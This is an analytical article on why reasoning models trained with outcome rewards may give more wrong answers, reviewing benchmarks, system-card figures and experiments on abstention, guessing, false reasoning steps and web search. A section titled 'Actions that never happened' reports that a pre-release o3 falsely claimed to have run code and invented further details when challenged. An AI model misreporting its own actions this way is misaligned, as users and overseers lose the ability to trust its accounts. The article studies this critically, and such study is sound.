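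Yao and colleagues then tested whether the models still held information about their own reliability that their answers did not reveal. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, that used a model's internal state at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They report that the probe became less accurate for models with only one kind of training, and conclude that these models had partly lost the information.

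The published numbers do not support this conclusion. Nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA. For MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, both are 15.5%, but a probe that labeled every one of the model's answers as wrong would have been right about 84.5% of the time. Either the table contains the wrong figures or the probe did not work, and in both cases the table is not evidence of what the models had lost.

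Finally, they checked whether training had overwritten facts the models learned earlier. The models whose parameters changed most did not always lose the most facts. GLM-4-Z1-32B's parameters had changed almost 300 times as much on average as DeepMath-Zero's, yet GLM-4-Z1-32B gained accuracy on both tests while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA. Average change is a crude measure, because a small change in the wrong place can do more harm than a large one elsewhere, but the comparison makes simple overwriting an unlikely explanation for DeepMath-Zero's decline.

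### OpenAI's models after o3

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives SimpleQA results without search for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The rates of right and wrong answers come from the card, and the last two columns are calculated from them, assuming the models abstained on every other question.

| Model | Reasoning model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Error rate among attempts (%) |
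|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | yes | 55 | 40 | 5 | 42 |
| o3 | yes | 54 | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| gpt-5-main | no | 46 | 47 | 7 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | no | 44 | 52 | 4 | 54 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | yes | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54 |
| o4-mini | yes | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | yes | 11 | 31 | 58 | 74 |

The two large reasoning models did better than the two non-reasoning models on every measure except abstention. o3, the model that prompted the concern, gave fewer wrong answers and more right ones than GPT-4o. OpenAI has not disclosed whether gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main come from the same pretrained model, so the difference in their results may not be due to reasoning. But the figures are hard to reconcile with a general rule that reasoning models hallucinate more.

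gpt-5-thinking improved only a little on o3. It gave about the same number of right answers and 6 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, mostly by abstaining on 5.

The change was much larger among the small models. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o4-mini, but also 2 fewer right ones. It abstained on about half the questions, while o4-mini attempted nearly all of them. It had not learned more facts, at least of the kind SimpleQA tests. If it had abstained at random, the error rate among its attempts would have stayed at o4-mini's 76%. The rate fell to 54%, so the model could identify many of the questions it was likely to get wrong.

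The models' ability to abstain when they don't know the answer is still limited. gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer, and the even smaller gpt-5-thinking-nano was wrong on about three-quarters. OpenAI also tested models on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with missing information or no possible answer. gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

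### Factuality in reports from 2026

OpenAI's system cards from 2026 report hallucinations on ChatGPT conversations instead of SimpleQA. Most of the tests use conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI warns that error rates in these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The cards' hallucination sections also don't specify whether the models could search, so the results are weaker evidence about what the models recall from memory.

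According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those by its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. The 23% probably means that the share of false claims fell by 23%. If the share of true claims had risen by 23%, GPT-5.4 could have been right on at most 81% of its claims (81% × 1.23 ≈ 100%).

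Under simple assumptions, the answers would have to contain about a quarter more claims. Suppose GPT-5.4 made 10 claims per response, each with an independent 10% chance of being false. About 65% of its responses would then contain at least one error. If GPT-5.5 reduced the chance to 7.7%, it would need to make 12 or 13 claims per response for 63% of its responses to contain one. A user who reads whole answers would hardly notice the drop from 65% to 63%.

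The choice of conversations may also favour newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, points out that a test built from known failures should give any new model a small advantage. Even if two models are equally accurate, they make different mistakes, and this test contains more of the mistakes the older model makes.

OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 write new replies in typical ChatGPT conversations and checked them for deceptive behaviour. The results suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects false positives, because removing personal details from the conversations may make true statements look invented. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI had not confirmed it when it published the card.

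OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had flagged an error. GPT-5.6 Sol was also significantly less likely to repeat the error the user had flagged. Larger models tended to do better than smaller ones.

OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT a month later and compared it with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced there. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for this update, reports that the updated model's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower on three sets of prompts: typical conversations with many factual claims, conversations with flagged errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, matched this reduction on the medical, legal and financial questions but improved by only about 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI ran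 the safety tests in this card at the lowest reasoning settings available in ChatGPT, so longer chains of thought probably don't explain the improvement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again uses flagged conversations. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its lead was largest at very low reasoning settings. This means Astra's accuracy depends less on reasoning than Sol's, but not that reasoning makes Astra's answers worse.

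OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying text describes a test of false statements about the model's own capabilities, on which Astra did about three times as well as Sol. The benchmark therefore seems to measure whether a model claims abilities it lacks, rather than whether it gets dates and names right.

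The AA-Omniscience benchmark includes other companies' models and tests them all from memory under the same rules. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, run at its high setting, has the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, so Argon answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon is second, at 11%. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% on the earlier version of the benchmark, and the difference is much too large for the change of version to explain.

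Non-reasoning models can score just as low. In an earlier edition of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis ranked MiniCPM5-1B, a very small non-reasoning model, first with a hallucination rate of 1%. When it did not know an answer, it almost always abstained or gave a partly correct one. The lowest rates thus have more to do with how readily a model abstains than with whether it reasons.

The accuracy results show a different pattern from the hallucination rates. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in that earlier edition, at 67%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 66% on Artificial Analysis' newer one. These figures set only an upper limit on wrong answers, because models can abstain. Opus 5.5 could have answered anywhere from 0% to 34% of the questions wrongly.

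Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult questions that people wrote for the company and that the model had to answer from memory. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent summary of the model's system card, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong, or 31% of the questions it attempted. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, answered only 41% correctly.

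A newer model can hallucinate more than an older one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, some weeks after Claude Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis measured its accuracy at 61%, compared with 65% for Fable 5. Fable 5 is the more capable and more expensive model, so comparing the two is more like comparing o3 with o4-mini than comparing o3 with o1.

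### Abstention and the type of question

Yao and colleagues tried to explain why DeepSeek had reported better results on SimpleQA for R1 while OpenAI had reported more hallucination for o3. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from the choice of measure. DeepSeek reported accuracy, and o3 was also more accurate than o1. o3 would count as an improvement by the standard that Yao and colleagues apply to their twelve models.

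On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers than o4-mini. By the same standard, though, it would count as more prone to hallucination, because its accuracy was two points lower.

Abstention could also affect the results for the twelve models. Yao and colleagues gave the pretrained models three worked examples to show them the format of an answer, which encourages a model to answer every question. If a reasoning model abstained on some questions that its starting model had guessed correctly, its accuracy would fall even as it made fewer false statements. This could explain a drop of two or three points on SimpleQA, where most of the models score very low, but it is less likely to explain a drop of 20 or 30 points on TriviaQA.

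The type of question can even reverse the result for a single model. After distillation, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA lost 5 points on SimpleQA and gained 1 on TriviaQA. Qwen3-14B also did worse on SimpleQA and better on TriviaQA.

The gap between two models can be larger on long answers than on short ones. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking's share of wrong answers was about 13% lower than o3's. On the long answers of LongFact and FActScore, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made more than 80% fewer factual errors than o3, both with and without browsing. The gap is probably larger there because a model can leave uncertain details out of a long answer.

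## Why reinforcement learning can make a model answer wrongly more often

OpenAI did not identify the cause of o3's result, and outsiders cannot repeat o3's training to look for it. Researchers have instead trained and tested open models and analyzed mathematically what an outcome reward encourages. Their work suggests five causes, several of which could operate at once. Some would make a model answer questions it used to skip, and others would make its answers less accurate.

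### Guessing beats abstaining

Whether a guess is worthwhile depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points. If a model has a chance p of being right, answering earns it on average

p − c × (1 − p)

This is above zero, and therefore better than abstaining, when

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. A 3-point penalty raises the threshold to 75%, and a 9-point penalty raises it to 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

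A simple outcome reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention. DeepSeek's method compares 16 attempts at the same question. If the model abstains 12 times and guesses 4 times, and one guess is right, that guess gets an advantage of about +3.87. The three wrong guesses and the twelve abstentions all get −0.26. If all four guesses are wrong, every attempt gets zero and the question has no effect on the model. Over many questions, training makes guessing more common because it sometimes rewards a guess but never an abstention.

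o3's results on PersonQA fit this account. Its additional answers, compared with o1, were right about 41% of the time. This is above the threshold for a plain accuracy score, which is zero, and below the 50% threshold for a score that deducts a point per error.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to how companies develop models. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is the version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* published in *Nature* in April 2026. They reviewed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so they can select for guessing without intending to.

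Kalai and colleagues tested a simple check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The check reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who ranks models by accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave the check out.

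The other half of the theory, about pretraining, explains why the guesses are so often wrong. The supplement to the *Nature* paper uses the Good–Turing estimate to prove the rule of thumb about birthdays that appear only once. This statistical method uses the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item drawn will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, roughly a fifth of the birthdays drawn from the same source will be missing from the training text, and the model has no pattern to work them out from. The result holds even if the training text contains plenty of examples of people admitting ignorance.

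Pretraining alone cannot explain the difference between o1 and o3, since both models went through it. It leaves gaps in their knowledge, and the scoring explains why later training might lead them to fill those gaps with guesses.

The scoring argument implies the direction of the effect but not its size. A model trained only on a reward with no penalty for errors should eventually stop abstaining altogether. Yet OpenAI trained all its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning, and o1 still abstained on about 37% of PersonQA questions. Either some other part of o1's training must have preserved abstention, or its reinforcement learning did little to reward guesses about people.

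Removing the incentive to guess also does not remove the overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues told the same four models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Training may have made guessing a habit that an instruction cannot undo, or the models may be poor at estimating their own chance of being right. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

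Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, described the original work in a talk as "entirely theoretical". Much of the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models uses mathematics and programming problems, which rarely depend on obscure facts. The theory can explain o3 only if a habit of guessing at mathematics carries over to questions about people.

### Training on problems that always have an answer

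In one math problem, consecutive whole numbers beginning with 1 are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one of them, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The erased number must be 7. Without the words "beginning with 1", the problem has no single solution. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) gave this shortened version to a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

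Shi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on mathematics never rewards a model for noticing that a problem is impossible, because the training problems have known solutions. To test this, they trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems, rewarding only right answers. They then measured how often the models replied "I don't know" to questions without an answer, including altered word problems and factual questions such as where all aliens are located. The questions came with an instruction to give this reply if the model did not know the answer.

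All four models refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Across the four models and three tests, the refusal rate after training was below 10% in 11 of 12 cases. The factual questions matter most because the models had trained only on mathematics, so the loss of abstention had spread to a different kind of question, as the guessing theory requires.

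Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by deleting a key fact, making it vague or adding a contradiction. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares the results of ordinary and mixed training, in percent.

| Model | Refused, unanswerable word problems | Refused, unanswerable factual questions | Correct, school mathematics | Correct, 2023 competition |
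|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |

Three of the models refused far more often than they had before any reinforcement learning. The smallest hardly changed, although its refusal rate also reached about 90% when the share of unanswerable problems rose to 30%. This is strong evidence that the choice of problems and rewards controls abstention, and that reinforcement learning does not necessarily destroy it.

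The change lowered accuracy on solvable problems. A drop of 8 points on the competition is only about three of its 40 problems, but accuracy fell for all four models. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on the solvable tests fell from about 55% to 45%. Faulty training problems may explain some of the decline. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and judged about 87% of them properly unanswerable, so the training probably rewarded the models for refusing some problems they could have solved.

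These experiments also differ from PersonQA, which presumably asks questions that have answers, though the model may not know them. Shi and colleagues gave a reward of zero for "I don't know" on any solvable problem, however hard, so their models still had an incentive to guess at those. All five of their tests with solvable questions were mathematical, so a model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions may have learned to recognise them, or it may refuse factual questions in general, including ones it could answer.

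*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of question, combining 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others lack necessary information. For example, one question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. Abstaining includes asking for the missing detail or pointing out the problem. A small language model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human judgments 88% of the time on a sample.

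Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled LLaMA and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, which they had been trained for, and often made up information missing from the questions. Both models had learned by imitating chains of thought, so the widely quoted 24% figure does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

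A separate test in the same study gives more direct evidence, because it compared copies of Tülu 3, an open model, that its developers had released from successive stages of training. The model first imitated example answers, then learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that software could check. The first two stages made the model abstain more often on most kinds of question where it should. Reinforcement learning then lowered the abstention rate. Kirichenko and colleagues found consistent results with a larger version of the model.

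The exception was questions with missing information, like the one about the dog. Tülu 3 became much less likely to abstain on these in the first stage, before any reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples included too few questions of this type. Imitating examples that always contain an answer can evidently also teach a model to answer everything.

Models' chains of thought suggest that they lose the tendency to abstain more than the ability to notice a problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning models expressed more doubt in their chains of thought than in their final answers, which were often definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models recognize internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Both results are what one would expect if training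 had rewarded definite answers.

### Rewarding false steps that lead to right answers

Suppose a model has to name the present-day country where Mozart was born. It reasons that Mozart was born in Vienna and that Vienna is in Austria, and it answers "Austria". The answer is right, but Mozart was born in Salzburg. An outcome reward makes the whole chain of thought more probable, including the false sentence about Vienna. If a user later asks for the city, the model may be more likely to answer "Vienna". Training can also make a true statement less probable if it appears in an attempt that ends in a wrong answer.

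This mechanism could make a model less accurate without changing how often it abstains. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that outcome rewards cause hallucinations partly in this way. They first compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three tests. In TruthfulQA (English) and HalluQA (Chinese), the model writes answers and another model judges whether they are true. In HaluEval-QA, the model has to choose the correct one of two answers to a question.

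The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct responses, with the ordinary model's score first. Li and Ng measured GPT-4o and o1 but did not treat them as a pair.

| Models compared | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → DeepSeek distillation | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
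| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → DeepSeek distillation | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

Li and Ng conclude that training for reasoning greatly increases hallucination, but their figures support this less strongly than they appear to. HaluEval-QA offers two choices, so random guessing should score about 50%, yet the distilled Qwen model scored 11.6%. A model can score this low only if it strongly prefers false answers or if the software can't find a readable choice in many of its responses. The second explanation is more likely, because the model had to put its choice between particular markers, and small reasoning models sometimes never finish their chain of thought. If so, some of the measured hallucination is unfinished or badly formatted output.

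The results for the larger models also conflict. R1 did worse than V3 on all three tests, but Yao and colleagues found that R1 did slightly better than V3 on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. In Li and Ng's own table, o1 did better than GPT-4o on every test.

Li and Ng then examined 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of R1's errors began with a false step in its reasoning. The next most common problem was that the reasoning was sound but the answer contradicted it. In other cases, R1 reached the right answer, then kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one. But a model that writes a long chain of thought before answering will make most of its mistakes in that chain, whatever their cause. The sample also leaves out questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so it cannot show whether reasoning did more harm than good.

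Their theoretical argument has three parts, none of which deals with false steps that lead to right answers:

- Unstable learning. If the model has a small chance p of answering correctly, most attempts earn nothing and teach it nothing, while a rare success causes a large change. Relative to the average change, the typical variation is √((1 − p) ÷ p). This is 1 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%.
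- Randomness. To find rare right answers at all, the model has to keep trying varied ones, and many of these will be false.
- Getting stuck. If the model gives the same wrong answer in every attempt, it always earns zero, and the training has no signal that would move it to another answer.

The first point describes the noise correctly, but noise alone need not push a model towards false statements. The second describes what the training needs to succeed, but Li and Ng do not show that trained models remain that random. The third explains why training can fail to correct a confident error, but not why the model would make more errors than before.

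Their most useful evidence is a new training method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). It splits each chain of thought into sentences and has a checking model compare every sentence with relevant passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The reward for the whole attempt is then

reward = (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) + average sentence score

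FSPO also adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence. If an attempt has a positive advantage, FSPO reverses the sign for any sentence that the passages contradict. In the Mozart example, the training would make the sentence about Vienna less probable even though the answer was right. If an attempt has a negative advantage, FSPO makes it positive for the sentences that the passages support.

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with FSPO on 2,000 factual questions and with ordinary outcome rewards on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Its score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, and from 65.2% to 89.5% on a set of school mathematics problems. Part of the gain on HaluEval-QA may again come from better formatting, which any training with strict rewards would teach.

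A fairer comparison is between FSPO and ordinary outcome training on the same questions. Li and Ng report that FSPO did better throughout training on both HaluEval-QA and a mathematics test, and that its chains of thought were more factual without being longer. It also beat a version that added the sentence scores to the reward without adjusting individual sentences, so judging each step helps. These results are only indirect evidence for the proposed cause, because rewarding true sentences would probably make a model more factual wherever its errors came from. Results on HaluEval-QA improved as the number of factual training questions rose to 2,000, but were worse with 4,000 and 8,000.

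### Thinking longer and answering more

Reinforcement learning also makes chains of thought longer, as it did for R1-Zero. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) studied how longer reasoning affects factual answers without search. They ran 14 reasoning models on SimpleQA and two other sets of factual questions and varied how long each model reasoned. They used a model's own setting for this if it had one, and otherwise added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. They told most of the models to answer only if they were sure.

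Longer reasoning rarely made the models more accurate. Accuracy barely changed for o4-mini when its reasoning became more than eight times as long. The share of wrong answers often rose, by 9 percentage points for GPT-5 on SimpleQA, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for the open model gpt-oss-20b. It fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini on SimpleQA and by more than 12 for a distilled Qwen model.

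Zhao and colleagues then looked at the questions on which a model hallucinated at one reasoning length but not the other. Longer reasoning had mostly changed which questions the models attempted. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had previously abstained on. For Grok-3 mini, which improved, 93% of the wrong answers that disappeared became abstentions.

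One chain of thought shows how this can happen. When gpt-oss-20b was asked what year a researcher received an honour, it considered a few possibilities at its low setting and abstained. At the high setting, it first suggested "maybe in 2005", then mentioned checking the person's CV and a list of fellows, neither of which it could see, and wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe.

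A further measurement offered as evidence is less convincing. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the chain of thought at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. But the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after about three times as many words. The model therefore does not seem to have settled on it sooner.

Information theory explains why accuracy hardly moves. Without search, everything the model writes comes from its parameters and the question, so no amount of thinking can add information about the answer that was not already there. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model contains an amount of information I about which is right, then

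chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) ÷ log m

For a birthday about which the model has no information, I is 0 and m is 365, so the bound is about 88%. The true figure for a blind guess is higher, at 99.7%, but the bound applies to every method of reasoning. It counts abstentions as failures, so it does not determine how many false answers a user receives. That also depends on how often the model answers:

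wrong-answer share = share of questions attempted × error rate among attempts

If the bound keeps accuracy fixed and longer reasoning increases the number of attempts, the wrong answers must increase.

The theory is consistent with Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking can help when a model has stored a fact but cannot recall it directly. Zhao and colleagues agree that some reasoning can be better than none, but their results are about whether adding more helps. They also tested GPT-5 mini on questions that require finding obscure documents. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without one, its reasoning grew to nearly 20 times its original length, but accuracy stayed the same and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

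It isn't clear why longer reasoning makes many models more willing to answer, and Zhao and colleagues don't settle the question. An outcome reward is one possible cause, if long chains of thought in training usually ended in an answer and the successful ones earned a reward. But Grok-3 mini, also a reasoning model, abstained more often when it reasoned for longer. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, longer reasoning made s1.1 abstain less on some questions and had mixed effects on o1.

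### Actions that never happened

Some of o3's false statements were about its own work. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues. They tested a version of o3 that had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run programs. In one conversation it claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. When users questioned such claims, o3 tended to make up more to defend them. OpenAI's other reasoning models also made such false claims more often than its ordinary models.

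Transluce suggested several causes. One is again the outcome reward, since acting as if a tool were available may help a model reach right answers in training, and the behavior may then persist when the tool is missing. Another is that OpenAI's software removed its reasoning models' chain of thought from the conversation after each answer. If a user then asked how the model had found a result, the model had no record of its reasoning, and a plausible invented account was the easiest text to produce. Transluce could not test these hypotheses by changing o3's training. PersonQA does not measure false claims about tool use or past reasoning, so its hallucination rate does not depend on how common they are.

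### Which causes the experiments support

The loss of abstention is the best-supported explanation, because Shi and colleagues changed the training and the models' behaviour changed as a result. Their experiment also supports part of the guessing theory, since the models learned to give the reply that earned the reward. Kalai and colleagues did not train models with different penalties for errors, so their account of why models guess at answerable questions rests on mathematics and on how benchmarks award points. Zhao and colleagues changed the length of reasoning directly, but in finished models, so their work does not show whether reinforcement learning created the link between longer reasoning and more attempts. Li and Ng tested a remedy for false steps, but not whether outcome rewards had made those steps more common. Transluce's explanations fit what o3 did, but Transluce did not test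 them in an experiment.

The causes that reduce abstention fit o3's published results better than the reward for false reasoning steps does. If o3's reasoning had become less factual, it would probably have given fewer right answers, but it gave more than o1 on both PersonQA and SimpleQA. The published totals cannot rule out that o3 was somewhat less accurate on the questions both models attempted.

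## How much web search lowers the error rate

Web search can supply facts that longer thinking cannot. The simplest way to measure its effect is to ask one model the same questions with search on and off. On short questions with a published answer, search removes most errors. On long answers, its effect ranges from none to a reduction in errors of more than four-fifths. In a test where models had to cite a source for their claims, 29% to 53% of the claims still failed a check with search on, depending on the model and the subject.

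### Short questions with a published answer

Gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly without web search. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it answered 95.1% correctly with web search. GPT-4o answered 44% correctly without web search, while GPT-4o Search Preview, a version of the model for web search, answered 90% correctly.

SimpleQA suits search particularly well because every question came with a link to a page that supported the answer. The questions and reference answers are also public, so a model with search could in principle find the answers themselves.

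Scores this high leave little room to compare models. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so a model that made no mistakes would score around 97%. At that level, a lead of one or two points may only mean that a model happened to match more of the faulty reference answers. Fan and colleagues therefore consider the test largely saturated for models that can browse.

### Questions that take several searches

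FACTS Search, the search test Cheng and colleagues built, is harder. One of its 1,884 questions asks which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. The model has to find out who created the series, list his films and compare their release dates. People wrote 328 of the questions, and software generated the rest from Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Three people then checked that each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. Every model used the same search engine, Brave.

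Two results from this test give very different estimates of how much search helps. For nearly half of the questions, the software had replaced a name with a description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" for John Lennon. Google's Gemini models of the time answered 30% of these correctly without search and 38% with it. On the finished test, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0% without search to 60% with it. It scored 0% because Cheng and colleagues had removed every question it answered correctly from memory. It would probably get some of the remaining questions right on a second attempt without search, so 60 points overstates the gain. The 8-point gain was probably measured before that filtering, and may reflect how poorly older models searched.

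The next table compares the results with web search to those from FACTS Parametric, a separate test of 2,104 short questions that the models answered from memory. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Memory: right | Memory: wrong | Memory: abstained | Search: right | Search: wrong | Search: abstained |
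|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 22.2 | 1.4 | 83.8 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 13.3 | 77.7 | 13.2 | 9.1 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 1.9 | 74.8 | 17.9 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5 | 55.5 | 14.0 | 73.2 | 9.9 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 16.4 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 9.6 | 22.5 |
| o4-mini | 20.4 | 69.1 | 10.5 | 66.2 | 26.6 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 | 44.7 | 3.8 | 64.6 | 31.7 | 3.7 |

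The two tests use different questions, so the difference between the halves of the table does not measure the effect of search. Still, a model's stored knowledge evidently matters much less when it can look things up. From memory, the best model gave almost five times as many right answers as the worst, while with search the gap was less than a third.

o3 and GPT-4.1, a model that does not write a long chain of thought, gave similar numbers of wrong answers from memory. With search, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 32% of the questions and o3 on 18%. The two models differ in other ways, but the result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that more reasoning helped GPT-5 mini only when it had a search tool. A chain of thought can plan the next query and compare pages, and neither is possible from memory.

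A model that searches more can still be wrong more often. o4-mini averaged 4.66 searches per question and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.39, but o4-mini gave more than twice as many wrong answers.

GPT-5 made fewer mistakes than o3, partly because it abstained slightly more and partly because more of its attempts were right (85.5% compared with 80.7%). Peter Kirgis reported the same pattern on AssistantBench, another web search test, in a September 2025 post collected in *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*. He wrote that GPT-5 had higher precision and made fewer guesses than o3.

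Gemini 3 Pro's first place calls for some caution because Google built the benchmark that its own model leads, as Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out. However, Cheng and colleagues kept questions that earlier Gemini models had failed, which should have worked against Google. They also keep more than half of the search questions private, so developers cannot train on those.

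### Long answers with browsing on and off

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card has a more direct comparison of five reasoning models with and without browsing. OpenAI tested them on FActScore, where models write biographies, and on both parts of LongFact, which cover specific objects and broad concepts. OpenAI published the results with browsing in the chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The table gives the percentage of false claims, with the no-browsing figure first.

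| Model | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 → 0.9 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 7.8 → 2.1 |

Browsing helped most with biographies, which are full of dates, places and job titles that a model may not have stored. It cut the claim-level error rate there by 86% for o4-mini and by about three-quarters for each of the other models. On LongFact-Objects, the reductions ranged from 35% to 57%. On broad concepts, where the models made few mistakes from memory, gpt-5-thinking-nano's rate did not change with browsing and o4-mini's went up.

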